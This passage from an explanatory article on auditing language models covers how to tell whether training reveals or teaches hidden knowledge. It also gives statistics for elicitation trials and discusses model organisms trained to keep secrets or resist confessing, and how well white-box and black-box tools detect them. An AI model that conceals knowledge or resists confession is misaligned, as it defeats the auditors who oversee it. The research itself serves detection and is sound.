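An auditor could use the same design on the censored Qwen models by training them on true answers about some topics and testing them on others. The auditor would have to sort the answers carefully, because one about the dissident Liu Xiaobo might also contain facts about the Tiananmen protests. The design doesn't work for a single secret, such as one word, because it can't be split into training and test sets.

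### The same training on a model without the knowledge

The facts used in training may be related to the test facts even if they look independent. To check, the auditor can give the same training to a model that never learned any of these facts. If that model's score on the test facts also rises, the training is teaching those facts or helping the model guess them.

Deeb and Roger trained a model on part of another set of random birthdays, none of which it had seen before, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and taking the best score from several attempts tends to raise the result, so the training seems to have taught the model little or nothing about the remaining birthdays.

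The control also helps explain the study's weakest recoveries. When the researchers taught a model the random birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored 90%, a 35% recovery rate would mean a score of about 31.5%, nearly the same as that of the model that never knew the birthdays, so there may have been no real recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts only superficially, which makes them easy to remove. Researchers usually plant test secrets by fine-tuning too, so these secrets may also be easier to erase than knowledge from a model's original training.

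An earlier version of the study reached the opposite conclusion about birthdays, because retraining seemed to recover the facts after unlearning. In that version, a few names appeared twice with different dates. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

The study reports no such control for the historical dates and other facts from the original training, where the recovery was strongest. A capable model that knows nothing about twentieth-century history would be hard to find. One substitute is to write similar questions about events after the model's training data ended, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. A score that stayed near 25% would suggest that practice with dates doesn't help a model guess other dates.

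The control is easier to build for a planted secret. In the gender experiment, the auditor could give the same honesty training to the matched no-secret model described earlier, which should then guess the user's gender correctly about half the time. If it always guessed "female", the auditor would know that the training had taught a preference for that answer, and a correct answer from the "female" model would be only weak evidence that the training had revealed hidden knowledge.

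### How much information the training supplies

If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had most of what it needed beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, which is very little space for a complex new skill.

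Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount of information more directly. Their measure starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer in each training example, just before it trains on that example. The loss in bits is

loss = −log₂(probability of the correct answer)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, the loss is one bit, and at 25% it is two. The loss is also the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone with an identical copy of the model, since a good prediction leaves less to send. Adding up the losses over the first pass through the data gives the number of bits needed to send all the answers.

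Some of that cost would remain even with the fully trained model, because its predictions are still imperfect. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts this part:

EDL = total loss on the first pass − n × average loss of the final model on new examples

Here n is the number of training examples. The result estimates how much information the model absorbed that helps it with new examples from the same source.

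The following invented example uses eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first two models both finish with a loss of 0.5 bits on new questions, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the right answer.

| Case | Losses on the eight examples | Total | Final loss × 8 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model already has the skill | 2, then 0.5 seven times | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 bits |
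| The model has to learn the skill | 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 bits |
| The answers are random | 2 every time | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |

The model that already has the skill needs one example to identify the task. The model without the skill absorbs more than five times as much information to reach the same level. When the answers are random, training teaches nothing that helps with new questions, so the EDL is zero however long training lasts.

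A single example can have such a large effect because it can rule out many possible tasks at once. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one in eight. If the answer in the training example is "yes", the loss on that example is three bits, and the example leaves only one possible rule.

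Donoway and colleagues predict different patterns for revealing and teaching as the training set grows. When training reveals an existing skill, the total EDL soon stops rising, so the EDL per example falls. In the first row of the table, extending the training set to 80 examples would leave the total at 1.5 bits and cut the EDL per example from about 0.19 bits to about 0.02.

When training teaches a skill with many parts, the EDL per example rises before it falls. Suppose that the skill has K parts, each example covers one part at random, and knowing a part lowers the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. Then, on average,

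EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 parts worth one bit each, the model absorbs about 0.05 bits per example when trained on 10 examples, 0.30 when trained on 180, and 0.10 when trained on 1,000. The rate starts low because most test questions concern parts the model hasn't seen, and it eventually falls because most new examples repeat something the model already knows.

*Bits That Count* (2026) reports such patterns across several model families and finds that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information than revealing for comparable performance. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which teaching a model multiplication first reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

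### Where the measure stops working

EDL is less useful for small secrets. A user's gender is one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and a word chosen at random from 10,000 nouns is about 13 bits. Training can teach either secret with so little information that a low EDL doesn't show the model already knew it. Getting the secret by training only 100 parameters doesn't show this either, because 100 parameters can easily store a word.

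Lists of independent facts cause a different problem. If a model doesn't know any of the random birthdays, learning some won't help it with the others, so its EDL will be close to zero, as it is with random answers. The model's score on the facts left out of training is a simpler and clearer measure.

The measure also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. Honesty training breaks this assumption, because the model is trained on conversations about its own honesty and then tested on questions about censored history. The EDL of the honesty data would measure how much the model learned about those conversations, so we could infer little from it about the historical facts.

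Changing the learning rate can change the EDL even if the model and data stay the same, so comparisons need identical training settings. EDL can be negative when training makes the model worse on new examples. Learning the format of an answer also takes information, and a model that quickly picks up the format before slowly learning the skill may at first look as if it already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. So far, their theory covers training on examples with given answers but not reinforcement learning.

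### Whether the model could already produce the answer

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead ask whether the model could already produce the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes such a behaviour more common, and creation when training makes a behaviour reachable for the first time.

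Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In their version, training balances higher rewards against staying close to the original model. The best compromise is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its original behaviour. Suppose that a model reveals its secret in 1% of replies and refuses in the other 99%. If revealing earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of disclosure by e⁵, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:99 to 148:99, and the disclosure rate rises from 1% to 60%. The improvement is dramatic, but the model could already give the answer. An answer with an original probability of zero would stay at zero.

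Language models give almost every text a nonzero probability, so Li and Liu consider what a model can produce within a limited budget. Some behaviours are common, and others appear only after many attempts. Still others, such as writing a proof or carrying out a plan that uses several tools, need a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling will rarely complete. Training can make this last kind reachable if it includes search, feedback on intermediate steps or information from outside the model. Neither supervised training nor rewards can reinforce a behaviour that appears in no example or attempt.

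On both accounts, better performance after training doesn't show where the improvement came from, the answer depends on the model before training, and a small amount of training can have a large effect. EDL measures what the model absorbs during training, whereas Li and Liu's test depends on what it could produce beforehand. Their account also covers reinforcement learning, but it is a theoretical argument without experiments of its own. They say the set of reachable behaviours has no single correct estimate.

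The accounts can disagree about the locked maths models. Without the password, a model imitating Pythia 1B solved so few problems that reinforcement learning had little success to reinforce, yet a few good demonstrations restored most of its ability. By Li and Liu's test, the demonstrations may have created an ability, because the model could not practically reach correct solutions without them. The small amount of training suggests instead that the ability was already there, which is correct because the researchers had put it there.

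Sampling the original model can mislead in the other direction too. A model that has never learned the user's gender will still guess it correctly half the time, so producing an answer doesn't show that the model knows it. Conversely, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's internal states can rank the right answer first even when that answer never appears in 1,000 attempts. The number of attempts needed is useful evidence of how strongly a model withholds an answer, but the auditor still needs a no-secret model to show whether the answer reflects knowledge.

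### What unrelated honesty data can prove

Honesty training raised the share of relevant facts that one censored Qwen model stated from 26% to 73%. The training used no examples about the censored topics, so it almost certainly didn't teach the model those facts. Many of them are also too specific to guess, so the model must have learned most of them earlier.

We can't conclude that learning to be honest brought out the models' hidden knowledge, because training on ordinary chat data also made them somewhat more truthful. Doshi and Stickland also showed that unrelated training can undo unlearning, and it may undo censorship just as easily.

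Greenblatt and colleagues tested something similar by training their locked models on the weak model's answers. Performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which is surprising because those answers demonstrate the poor performance that the auditor is trying to overcome. The effect was much smaller than with good demonstrations, and it was strongest when the training lasted four times as long, so it explains only a small part of the main result.

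The same check would work on the censored models. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy on the honesty data and another on the model's own refusals and false answers, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. If both copies revealed more facts, fine-tuning itself would be weakening the censorship. Only the difference between the copies would be evidence that the content of the honesty examples helped, and even that difference could arise partly because training on false answers made the second copy reveal less. A third copy trained on neutral text would help to separate these two effects.

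## Calculating the effect: a worked trial

Each control described so far produces a disclosure rate, and an experimenter calculates the method's effect by subtracting one rate from another. The invented trial below shows the arithmetic and how much of a result could be luck.

A target model has learned 100 facts about a company and has been trained to withhold them. The experimenter writes one question about each fact. The method forces the model's reply to begin with words that lead towards the answer, and the sham forces an opening of the same length that does not lead towards it. The target answers every question ten times in each arm, for a total of 1,000 replies per arm, and a blinded judge marks each reply. A no-secret model answers the same questions with and without the method.

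| Replies that state the fact | Untreated | Sham | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 12% | 31% | 46% |
| No-secret model | 2% | not run | 4% |

### From rates to effects

The whole method adds 46 − 12 = 34 percentage points. The sham adds 31 − 12 = 19 points, which come from a generic disturbance, here the presence of any opening. The other 46 − 31 = 15 points come from the named ingredient, the words that lead towards the answer. An auditor could therefore have got more than half of the gain by starting the reply with almost any words.

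Some of the matches are lucky guesses. The no-secret model can't know the facts, yet the method raises its rate from 2% to 4%. Subtracting that rise gives the effect net of guessing:

(46 − 12) − (4 − 2) = 32 points

This treats the target as guessing at the same rate as the no-secret model in all its replies. In fact a reply that states the fact from knowledge has no room for a guess. If guesses occur only in the remaining replies, then

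true disclosure rate = (measured rate − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

which gives 43.8% with the method and 10.2% without it, an effect of about 33.5 points. The choice of correction hardly matters here because guessing is rare. It matters a lot for a secret like the user's gender. If guessing gives 50% in both arms and the measured rates are 75% and 50%, simple subtraction gives an effect of 25 points and the formula gives 50.

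The experimenter didn't run the sham on the no-secret model, so the 15 points can't be corrected in the same way. If a neutral opening left the guessing rate at 2%, the ingredient's effect would be 13 points.

### Why ten replies are not ten pieces of evidence

If the model always reveals 46 of the facts under the method and never reveals the other 54, all ten replies to a question give the same result. The 1,000 replies then contain no more information than 100 would. Real models are less extreme, but they reveal some facts much more easily than others, so replies to the same question tend to agree.

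*GYROval*, a 2026 benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much this agreement costs. With n replies per question and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same question, the variance of the average is larger than for independent replies by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5 for ten replies, and 1,000 replies are worth about 180 independent ones.

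The remedy is to calculate one number per question, the share of disclosures under the method minus the share under the sham. Four of the 100 questions might look like this:

| Question | Sham | Method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +0.9 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Over all 100 questions, the differences average 0.15. Say their standard deviation is 0.40. The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move if the experimenter drew another 100 questions, is

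0.40 / √100 = 0.04

and the 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4, or about 15 ± 8 points. The ingredient probably adds between 7 and 23 points.

Treating all the replies as independent gives

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0215

and an interval of only ±4 points. The estimate is still 15, which makes the mistake easy to miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) guards against it by fixing the unit of analysis in advance, as a prompt together with all its paraphrases and replies.

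The error is just as large in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, found that intervals calculated over single attempts should typically have been about 1.5 times as wide.

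### Comparing each question with itself

The calculation above is a paired test because it compares the two arms on each question before averaging. Question B is easy in both arms and question D is hard in both, so neither adds noise to the comparison. An unpaired test would compare the two overall averages as if they came from different sets of questions. The spread between easy and hard questions would then widen the interval, in this trial to about ±10 points instead of ±8.

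The average difference is 3.75 standard errors from zero. If the leading words made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 trials.

Miller also shows where the remaining uncertainty comes from:

variance of the average difference = (ω² + σ²(method)/K + σ²(sham)/K) / n

n is the number of questions, and K is the number of replies per question in each arm. ω² measures how much the true effect differs between questions, and each σ² measures how much replies to the same question vary. If both σ² are 0.12, the trial's 0.40 breaks down as 0.40² = 0.136 + 0.024, where the first term comes from differences between questions and the second from variation between replies. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the questions. The same figures can be used to calculate the interval for other designs.

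| Questions | Replies per question in each arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | ±7.8 |
| 100 | 20 | ±7.5 |
| 200 | 10 | ±5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3.8 |

Increasing the number of replies per question from one to ten was well worth it, but going from ten to 20 would be nearly useless. The misleading ±4 is roughly what the experimenter would have got by asking the model 1,000 different questions once each.

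Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests of ability that the randomness of single answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. The same is true here with one reply per question (0.24 against 0.136), but averaging ten replies reverses it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Comparisons of elicitation methods may benefit less, because a method that works on some secrets and fails on others makes ω² large, and resampling does not reduce ω². A pilot can show how much resampling helps. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 random questions ten times each to decide how many repeats to use.

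Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise. A lower temperature changes the disclosure rate itself, and it can turn noise between replies into larger differences between questions, which extra replies can't average out.

### These questions or questions like them

The ±8 applies to a claim about other questions of the same kind. For a claim about only these 100 facts, the margin is ±3, because it includes the variation between replies but not the variation from which questions were drawn. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* called accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar questions "generalized accuracy", and warned that evaluators often report a figure without saying which they mean. The naive ±4 is too wide for the fixed set and too narrow for new questions.

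Both intervals rely on averages following a bell curve, which is doubtful in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 independent questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion about the 15-point effect, which is nearly four standard errors from zero.

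It matters more for the no-secret model. Its 2% represents 20 matching replies, which might all come from two easily guessed facts. The bell-curve interval for the guessing rate would then run from −0.7% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, gives about 0.6% to 7%. With no matches, the bell-curve interval would shrink to exactly zero, wrongly implying that guessing was impossible.

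Official guidance so far covers only part of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items by power analysis and report uncertainty, but its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the paired and clustered calculations, so evaluators have little reason to use the naive interval.

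### Trying many methods

If a team tests 13 independent useless methods at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%

If the team counts a method as successful only when its two-sided 95% interval lies wholly above zero, each useless method has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is still high, at 28%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 13 tests, each interval must cover 99.6% instead of 95%, which widens the ±8 to about ±12. The interval for the forced opening would still exclude zero, running from 3 to 27 points. *MisleadQA* (2026) makes a sensible compromise by naming two primary comparisons, correcting the intervals for those two, and labeling everything else exploratory.

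Correcting for the number of methods tested makes false successes rarer, but it doesn't stop the winner's measured effect from being exaggerated. With a standard error of four points, the highest-scoring of 13 useless methods will appear to beat the sham by nearly seven points on average. Retesting only the winner, on held-out questions, fixes both problems.

The trial needs enough held-out questions to detect the effect. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final result, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. In this trial, 25 held-out questions would give an interval of ±16 points, too wide to confirm an effect of 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size requires about 56 questions.

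If the 15 points came from held-out questions, it would be fair to conclude that the forced opening raises disclosure by 34 points, or about 32 after allowing for guesses. Any opening of that length would add 19 of the 34 points, and the leading words add the other 15, give or take 8.

### Whether the method caused one particular disclosure

An auditor with a single transcript may want to know whether the model would have disclosed the knowledge without the method. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that the model would not have disclosed the knowledge without the method, given that the auditor used the method and the model disclosed it.

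Take 100 runs with the method. On average 46 of them end in disclosure. If the experimenter assigned runs to the arms at random, the untreated arm shows that about 12 of these 100 would have disclosed anyway, though not which 12. At most, all 12 are among the 46, so the method was necessary for at least 34 of the 46:

lower bound = (0.46 − 0.12) / 0.46 ≈ 74%

At the other extreme, all 12 are among the 54 runs that stayed silent, which would mean that the method had stopped them from disclosing. The method was then necessary for every one of the 46:

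upper bound = min(0.46, 1 − 0.12) / 0.46 = 1

The lower bound is exact if the method never prevents a disclosure that would otherwise have happened (monotonicity). All 12 runs then disclose in both arms, and the probability is 74%. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held a manufacturer responsible when exposure more than doubled the rate of harm. More than doubling the rate guarantees a probability above 50%, and in this trial the disclosure rate nearly quadrupled.

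Monotonicity is easy to doubt for elicitation, because a forced opening could interrupt a model that was about to answer, and a threat could turn a hesitant reply into a refusal. The data can disprove monotonicity but can't confirm it. For example, if the true disclosure rate on a question is 80% without the method and 30% with it, the method must prevent disclosure in at least half of the runs on that question.

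Analyzing each question separately can also narrow the bounds. Kuroki (2012) showed this for background measurements in general in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the method raises disclosure from 5% to 50% on 90 of the questions and lowers it from 75% to 10% on the other ten. The overall rates are still 12% and 46%. The lower bound is 90% for a disclosure on one of the 90 questions and zero for a disclosure on one of the ten. Averaged over all the disclosures, the lower bound rises from 74% to 88%.

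The bounds also depend on the control. With the sham as the control, the lower bound is (0.46 − 0.31) / 0.46, or 33%, and the upper bound is again 100%. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a given disclosure needed some kind of opening, but much less confident that it needed this particular one. With either control, the model may still have guessed the fact, because a lucky guess prompted by the opening would also count as caused by the method.

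### Reading a null result

If a second method, a threat, scored three points higher than its own sham, with the same margin of ±8, the interval would run from −5 to 11. It would be a mistake to report that "threats don't work", because the threat may have no effect or may work nearly as well as the leading words in the forced opening.

Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect shows what a trial of this size could have found. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be at least

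(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.04 ≈ 0.11

or 11 points. If threats really added five points, this trial would miss the effect about three times in four, and detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions.

To claim that a method has no useful effect, the experimenter should decide beforehand the smallest effect that would matter. If that is ten points, an estimate of 1 ± 8 supports the claim because the whole interval lies below ten. An estimate of 3 ± 8 narrowly fails to support it because the interval extends to 11.

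If the model discloses 31% of the time under both the threat and its sham, the threat shows no effect relative to the sham, but disclosure is still 19 points higher than under plain questioning, the untreated arm. An average effect of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions on different questions, which the per-question differences would show.

A trial can show no effect because the trial itself is broken. The software may have left the threat out of the prompt, or the judge may be rejecting real disclosures. A good check is to run the same code with a method already known to work on that model. If that shows no effect either, the problem is in the trial.

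Another kind of null result occurs when a method finds nothing in a model that may or may not have a secret. Suppose that in earlier tests the method detected a secret in 60% of the models that had one and falsely reported one in 5% of those that didn't. A null result is then 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, times as likely from a model with a secret as from one without. An auditor who initially thought there was a 20% chance of a secret should lower that estimate to just under 10%. Without earlier tests on models with known secrets, the auditor would have no detection rate to use in this calculation and couldn't know how far to lower the estimate.

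## Whether the result holds for other models

A detection rate measured on models with known secrets is a guide to a new model only if the new model hides its secret in much the same way. Similarly, the invented trial's result of 15 ± 8 points applies only to further questions for the one model tested, and another model might give a very different result.

Suppose the experimenter repeats the trial on six models with different planted secrets and finds effects of 50, 35, 25, 10, 5 and −5 points. The average is 20 points and the standard deviation is 20.5, so

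standard error = 20.5 / √6 ≈ 8.4

With only six models, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from about −2 to 42 points. Asking each model thousands more questions would barely narrow it, because most of the variation is between models. The interval also assumes the six models are a fair sample of the ones the experimenter cares about. This assumption is hard to defend, because researchers usually plant secrets with a short round of fine-tuning, and few real secrets would arise that way.

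### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play the secret-word game, and one to express a love of cats.

The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each organism and its original model. They averaged the difference between the two models' internal states at the middle layer for the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the planted training, 20 to 80% of the top words decoded from the difference were relevant to it, depending on the model. When the researchers added the difference to the cat-loving model's internal states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about cat coffee.

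An agent with these readings and five prompts of its own identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts and no readings. Both agents also saw the organism's ordinary answers to the same 20 questions, so the extra prompts gave the agent without readings an advantage.

Methods that rely on traces of narrow training might not outperform others on a commercial model, because broad chat training left few or no such traces and an outside auditor rarely has the original model to compare with. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the part of the internal states that lay along the difference between the two models with the original model's values, predictions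 got worse on the training data and, in two of three models, improved on unrelated text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject. But in one small Llama model, the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, so the agents also had less to find.

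### A changed result in the secret-keeping study

Cywiński and colleagues revised their study because training the secret-word and gender models on so few relevant examples could have left artificial traces that made white-box methods look better than they were. For the revision, they mixed unrelated chat into the training data. In the first version, white-box methods did best on the secret word, and prefill-based methods did best on the other two secrets. In the revised version, prefill-based methods did best on all three.

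The revision is stronger evidence against the original white-box result than for prefilling. Even the best prefill-based method fails more than nine times in ten on direct questions about the secret word. The two versions also weren't part of a single experiment, so something besides the added chat may have contributed to the change. Still, anyone who chose a tool based on the first version's results would have credited it with a success that didn't hold after the models were retrained.

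### The same behaviour trained in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 versions of two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each version had one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

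Six of the seven training techniques start from a finished model and train it on example conversations, documents that convey the quirk indirectly, or pairs of replies in which the model learns to prefer one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each type of training data comes with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, reruns OLMo's original preference training with some of the pairs changed to fit the quirk. The researchers could do this because OLMo's developers publish its training data.

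They also made 96 variants by distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the answers of a model that already has the quirk (the teacher). The student and teacher came from different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

A model that mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations gives an auditing tool more to find than one that does so in 30%. To remove this difference, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new test prompts, nearly all the trained models had quirk rates within six percentage points of the rate for the integrated model with the same quirk. The exceptions, the OLMo cake models trained on documents, showed the quirk slightly less often. On unrelated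 prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of replies on average and never more than 1%.

The researchers then checked whether ordinary replies revealed the quirk. They gave a language model replies to unrelated prompts, without telling it the quirk, and had it guess what was unusual about the model that wrote them. It nearly always failed. It did better with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those out of the main results, along with the matching Gemma models and the students of both. But the guessing model couldn't choose the prompts. An auditor who asked for restaurant recommendations might soon notice the preference for Italian food, so the check doesn't show that finding the quirks requires white-box tools.

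### Blind and unblind scores

Szablewski and colleagues compared four white-box tools: activation oracles (a kind of describer), steering with the difference between the quirky model and its original, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes between layers. They also tried sparse autoencoders but found little usable signal.

They scored the oracles and steering blind. A language model that didn't know the quirk interpreted the tool's output, and a separate judge compared its conclusion with the truth. For the two lenses, a judge who knew the quirk counted the relevant words. The lens scores therefore measure how much evidence was present, and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have missed it. To find out how often irrelevant output would seem relevant, the researchers applied each quirk's judge to output from models with a different quirk.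 Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than this background level.

The table shows how often the activation oracles led to the right quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
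| Students of teachers given DPO after release | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

Testing only the directly trained models would give an accuracy more than two and a half times as high as testing only the distilled students, even though the two groups showed their quirks about equally often. Distillation lowered average accuracy for every quirk and both base models, by 5 to 55 points. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, whereas a student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary writing.

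Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for nearly every quirk, both with oracles and with steering. The logit lens was less consistent and worked fairly well on the integrated Italian-food model. Otherwise, no ranking of training techniques held across quirks, tools and base models, so an experimenter can't correct for a training method that makes quirks easier to detect by subtracting a fixed number of points.

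Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Some of the added chat data contained many duplicates, which may have weakened its effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that mixed training data makes a test realistic. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were generally harder to read than those trained on data from existing collections, although the two groups showed the quirk equally often.

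Random variation in training probably does not explain these differences. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders changed their scores only slightly, but the cake quirk was already hard to read, so the scores had less room to vary. The study also used only small models, and its quirks were harmless habits and false beliefs. A model that conceals something may behave differently.

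### Documents and demonstrations

AuditBench shows similar differences in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour appeared, and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Fine-tuning used only edited replies that revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and the resulting models confessed less. Averaged over the tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and fine-tuning, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained with demonstrations and KTO.

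The training also changed whether the tools helped. The next table gives the average change in success when the agent had a white-box tool as well as ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Fine-tuned not to confess | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

A team would conclude that white-box tools help auditors if it tested only the models in the top left cell, but that the tools hinder them if it tested only KTO models.

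The success of the best black-box tool, which runs batches of plain-text prompts, also depends on how the model was trained. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models fine-tuned not to confess, and in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models trained with KTO. On models trained with demonstrations and KTO, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

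Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than untrained Llama did, but they didn't make the behaviour equally strong across models. Some of the gap between models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations may therefore come from differences in how strong the behaviour was. This matters less for choosing between tools, since every tool was tested on the same models.

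### Criteria for a good model organism

Models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in ways that affect the tools. Wang and colleagues describe two cake-baking models from the *Lottery* collection that both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time. In ordinary chat, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself.

One proposal is to judge a model organism by whether training installed the behaviour, whether the model kept its general abilities, and whether its outputs still look natural.

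| What to check | How to measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears with its trigger present and with the trigger removed | Often with the trigger, rarely without |
| Abilities | Tests of general knowledge, subject knowledge and conversation | As good as the original model |
| Natural reasoning text | A judge tries to tell the organism's reasoning from the original's | Right 50% of the time, as by guessing |
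| Natural internal states | Share of words decoded from the difference between the two models that relate to the training | 0% |

The researchers convert the ability and naturalness results to a scale on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original. For reasoning text, the score is

2 × (1 − judge's accuracy), up to a maximum of 1

so a judge who is right 75% of the time gives the model a score of 0.5. The published car-buying models from *Pando* averaged about 0.47.

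These checks can change how we interpret a tool's failure. Across 19 *Lottery* models, the logit lens tended to score higher on models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A low score may mean that the training hid the quirk well, or that it damaged the model. The *Lottery* matched its models on behaviour, but that can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

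new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the fully trained model. At 0.6 and below, it was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. As the weights moved back toward their original values, the model's medical accuracy recovered and its reasoning became more natural again.

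Wang and colleagues' advice on unrelated chat conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much of it as possible. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, mixing made the reasoning text less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, the share of answers written as bullet lists rose from 1.5% in the original model to 11.1%. These models' internal states had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was almost nothing to remove. An experimenter can measure the traces in a particular model first and add chat only if they are present.

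Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee realism. The criteria are only correlated with the tools' success, and the direction of the correlation varies. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in race-biased models that had better medical accuracy, but less of the bias in gender-biased models that were better at conversation. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for these particular measures without making their models more realistic.

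### Planted and natural secrets

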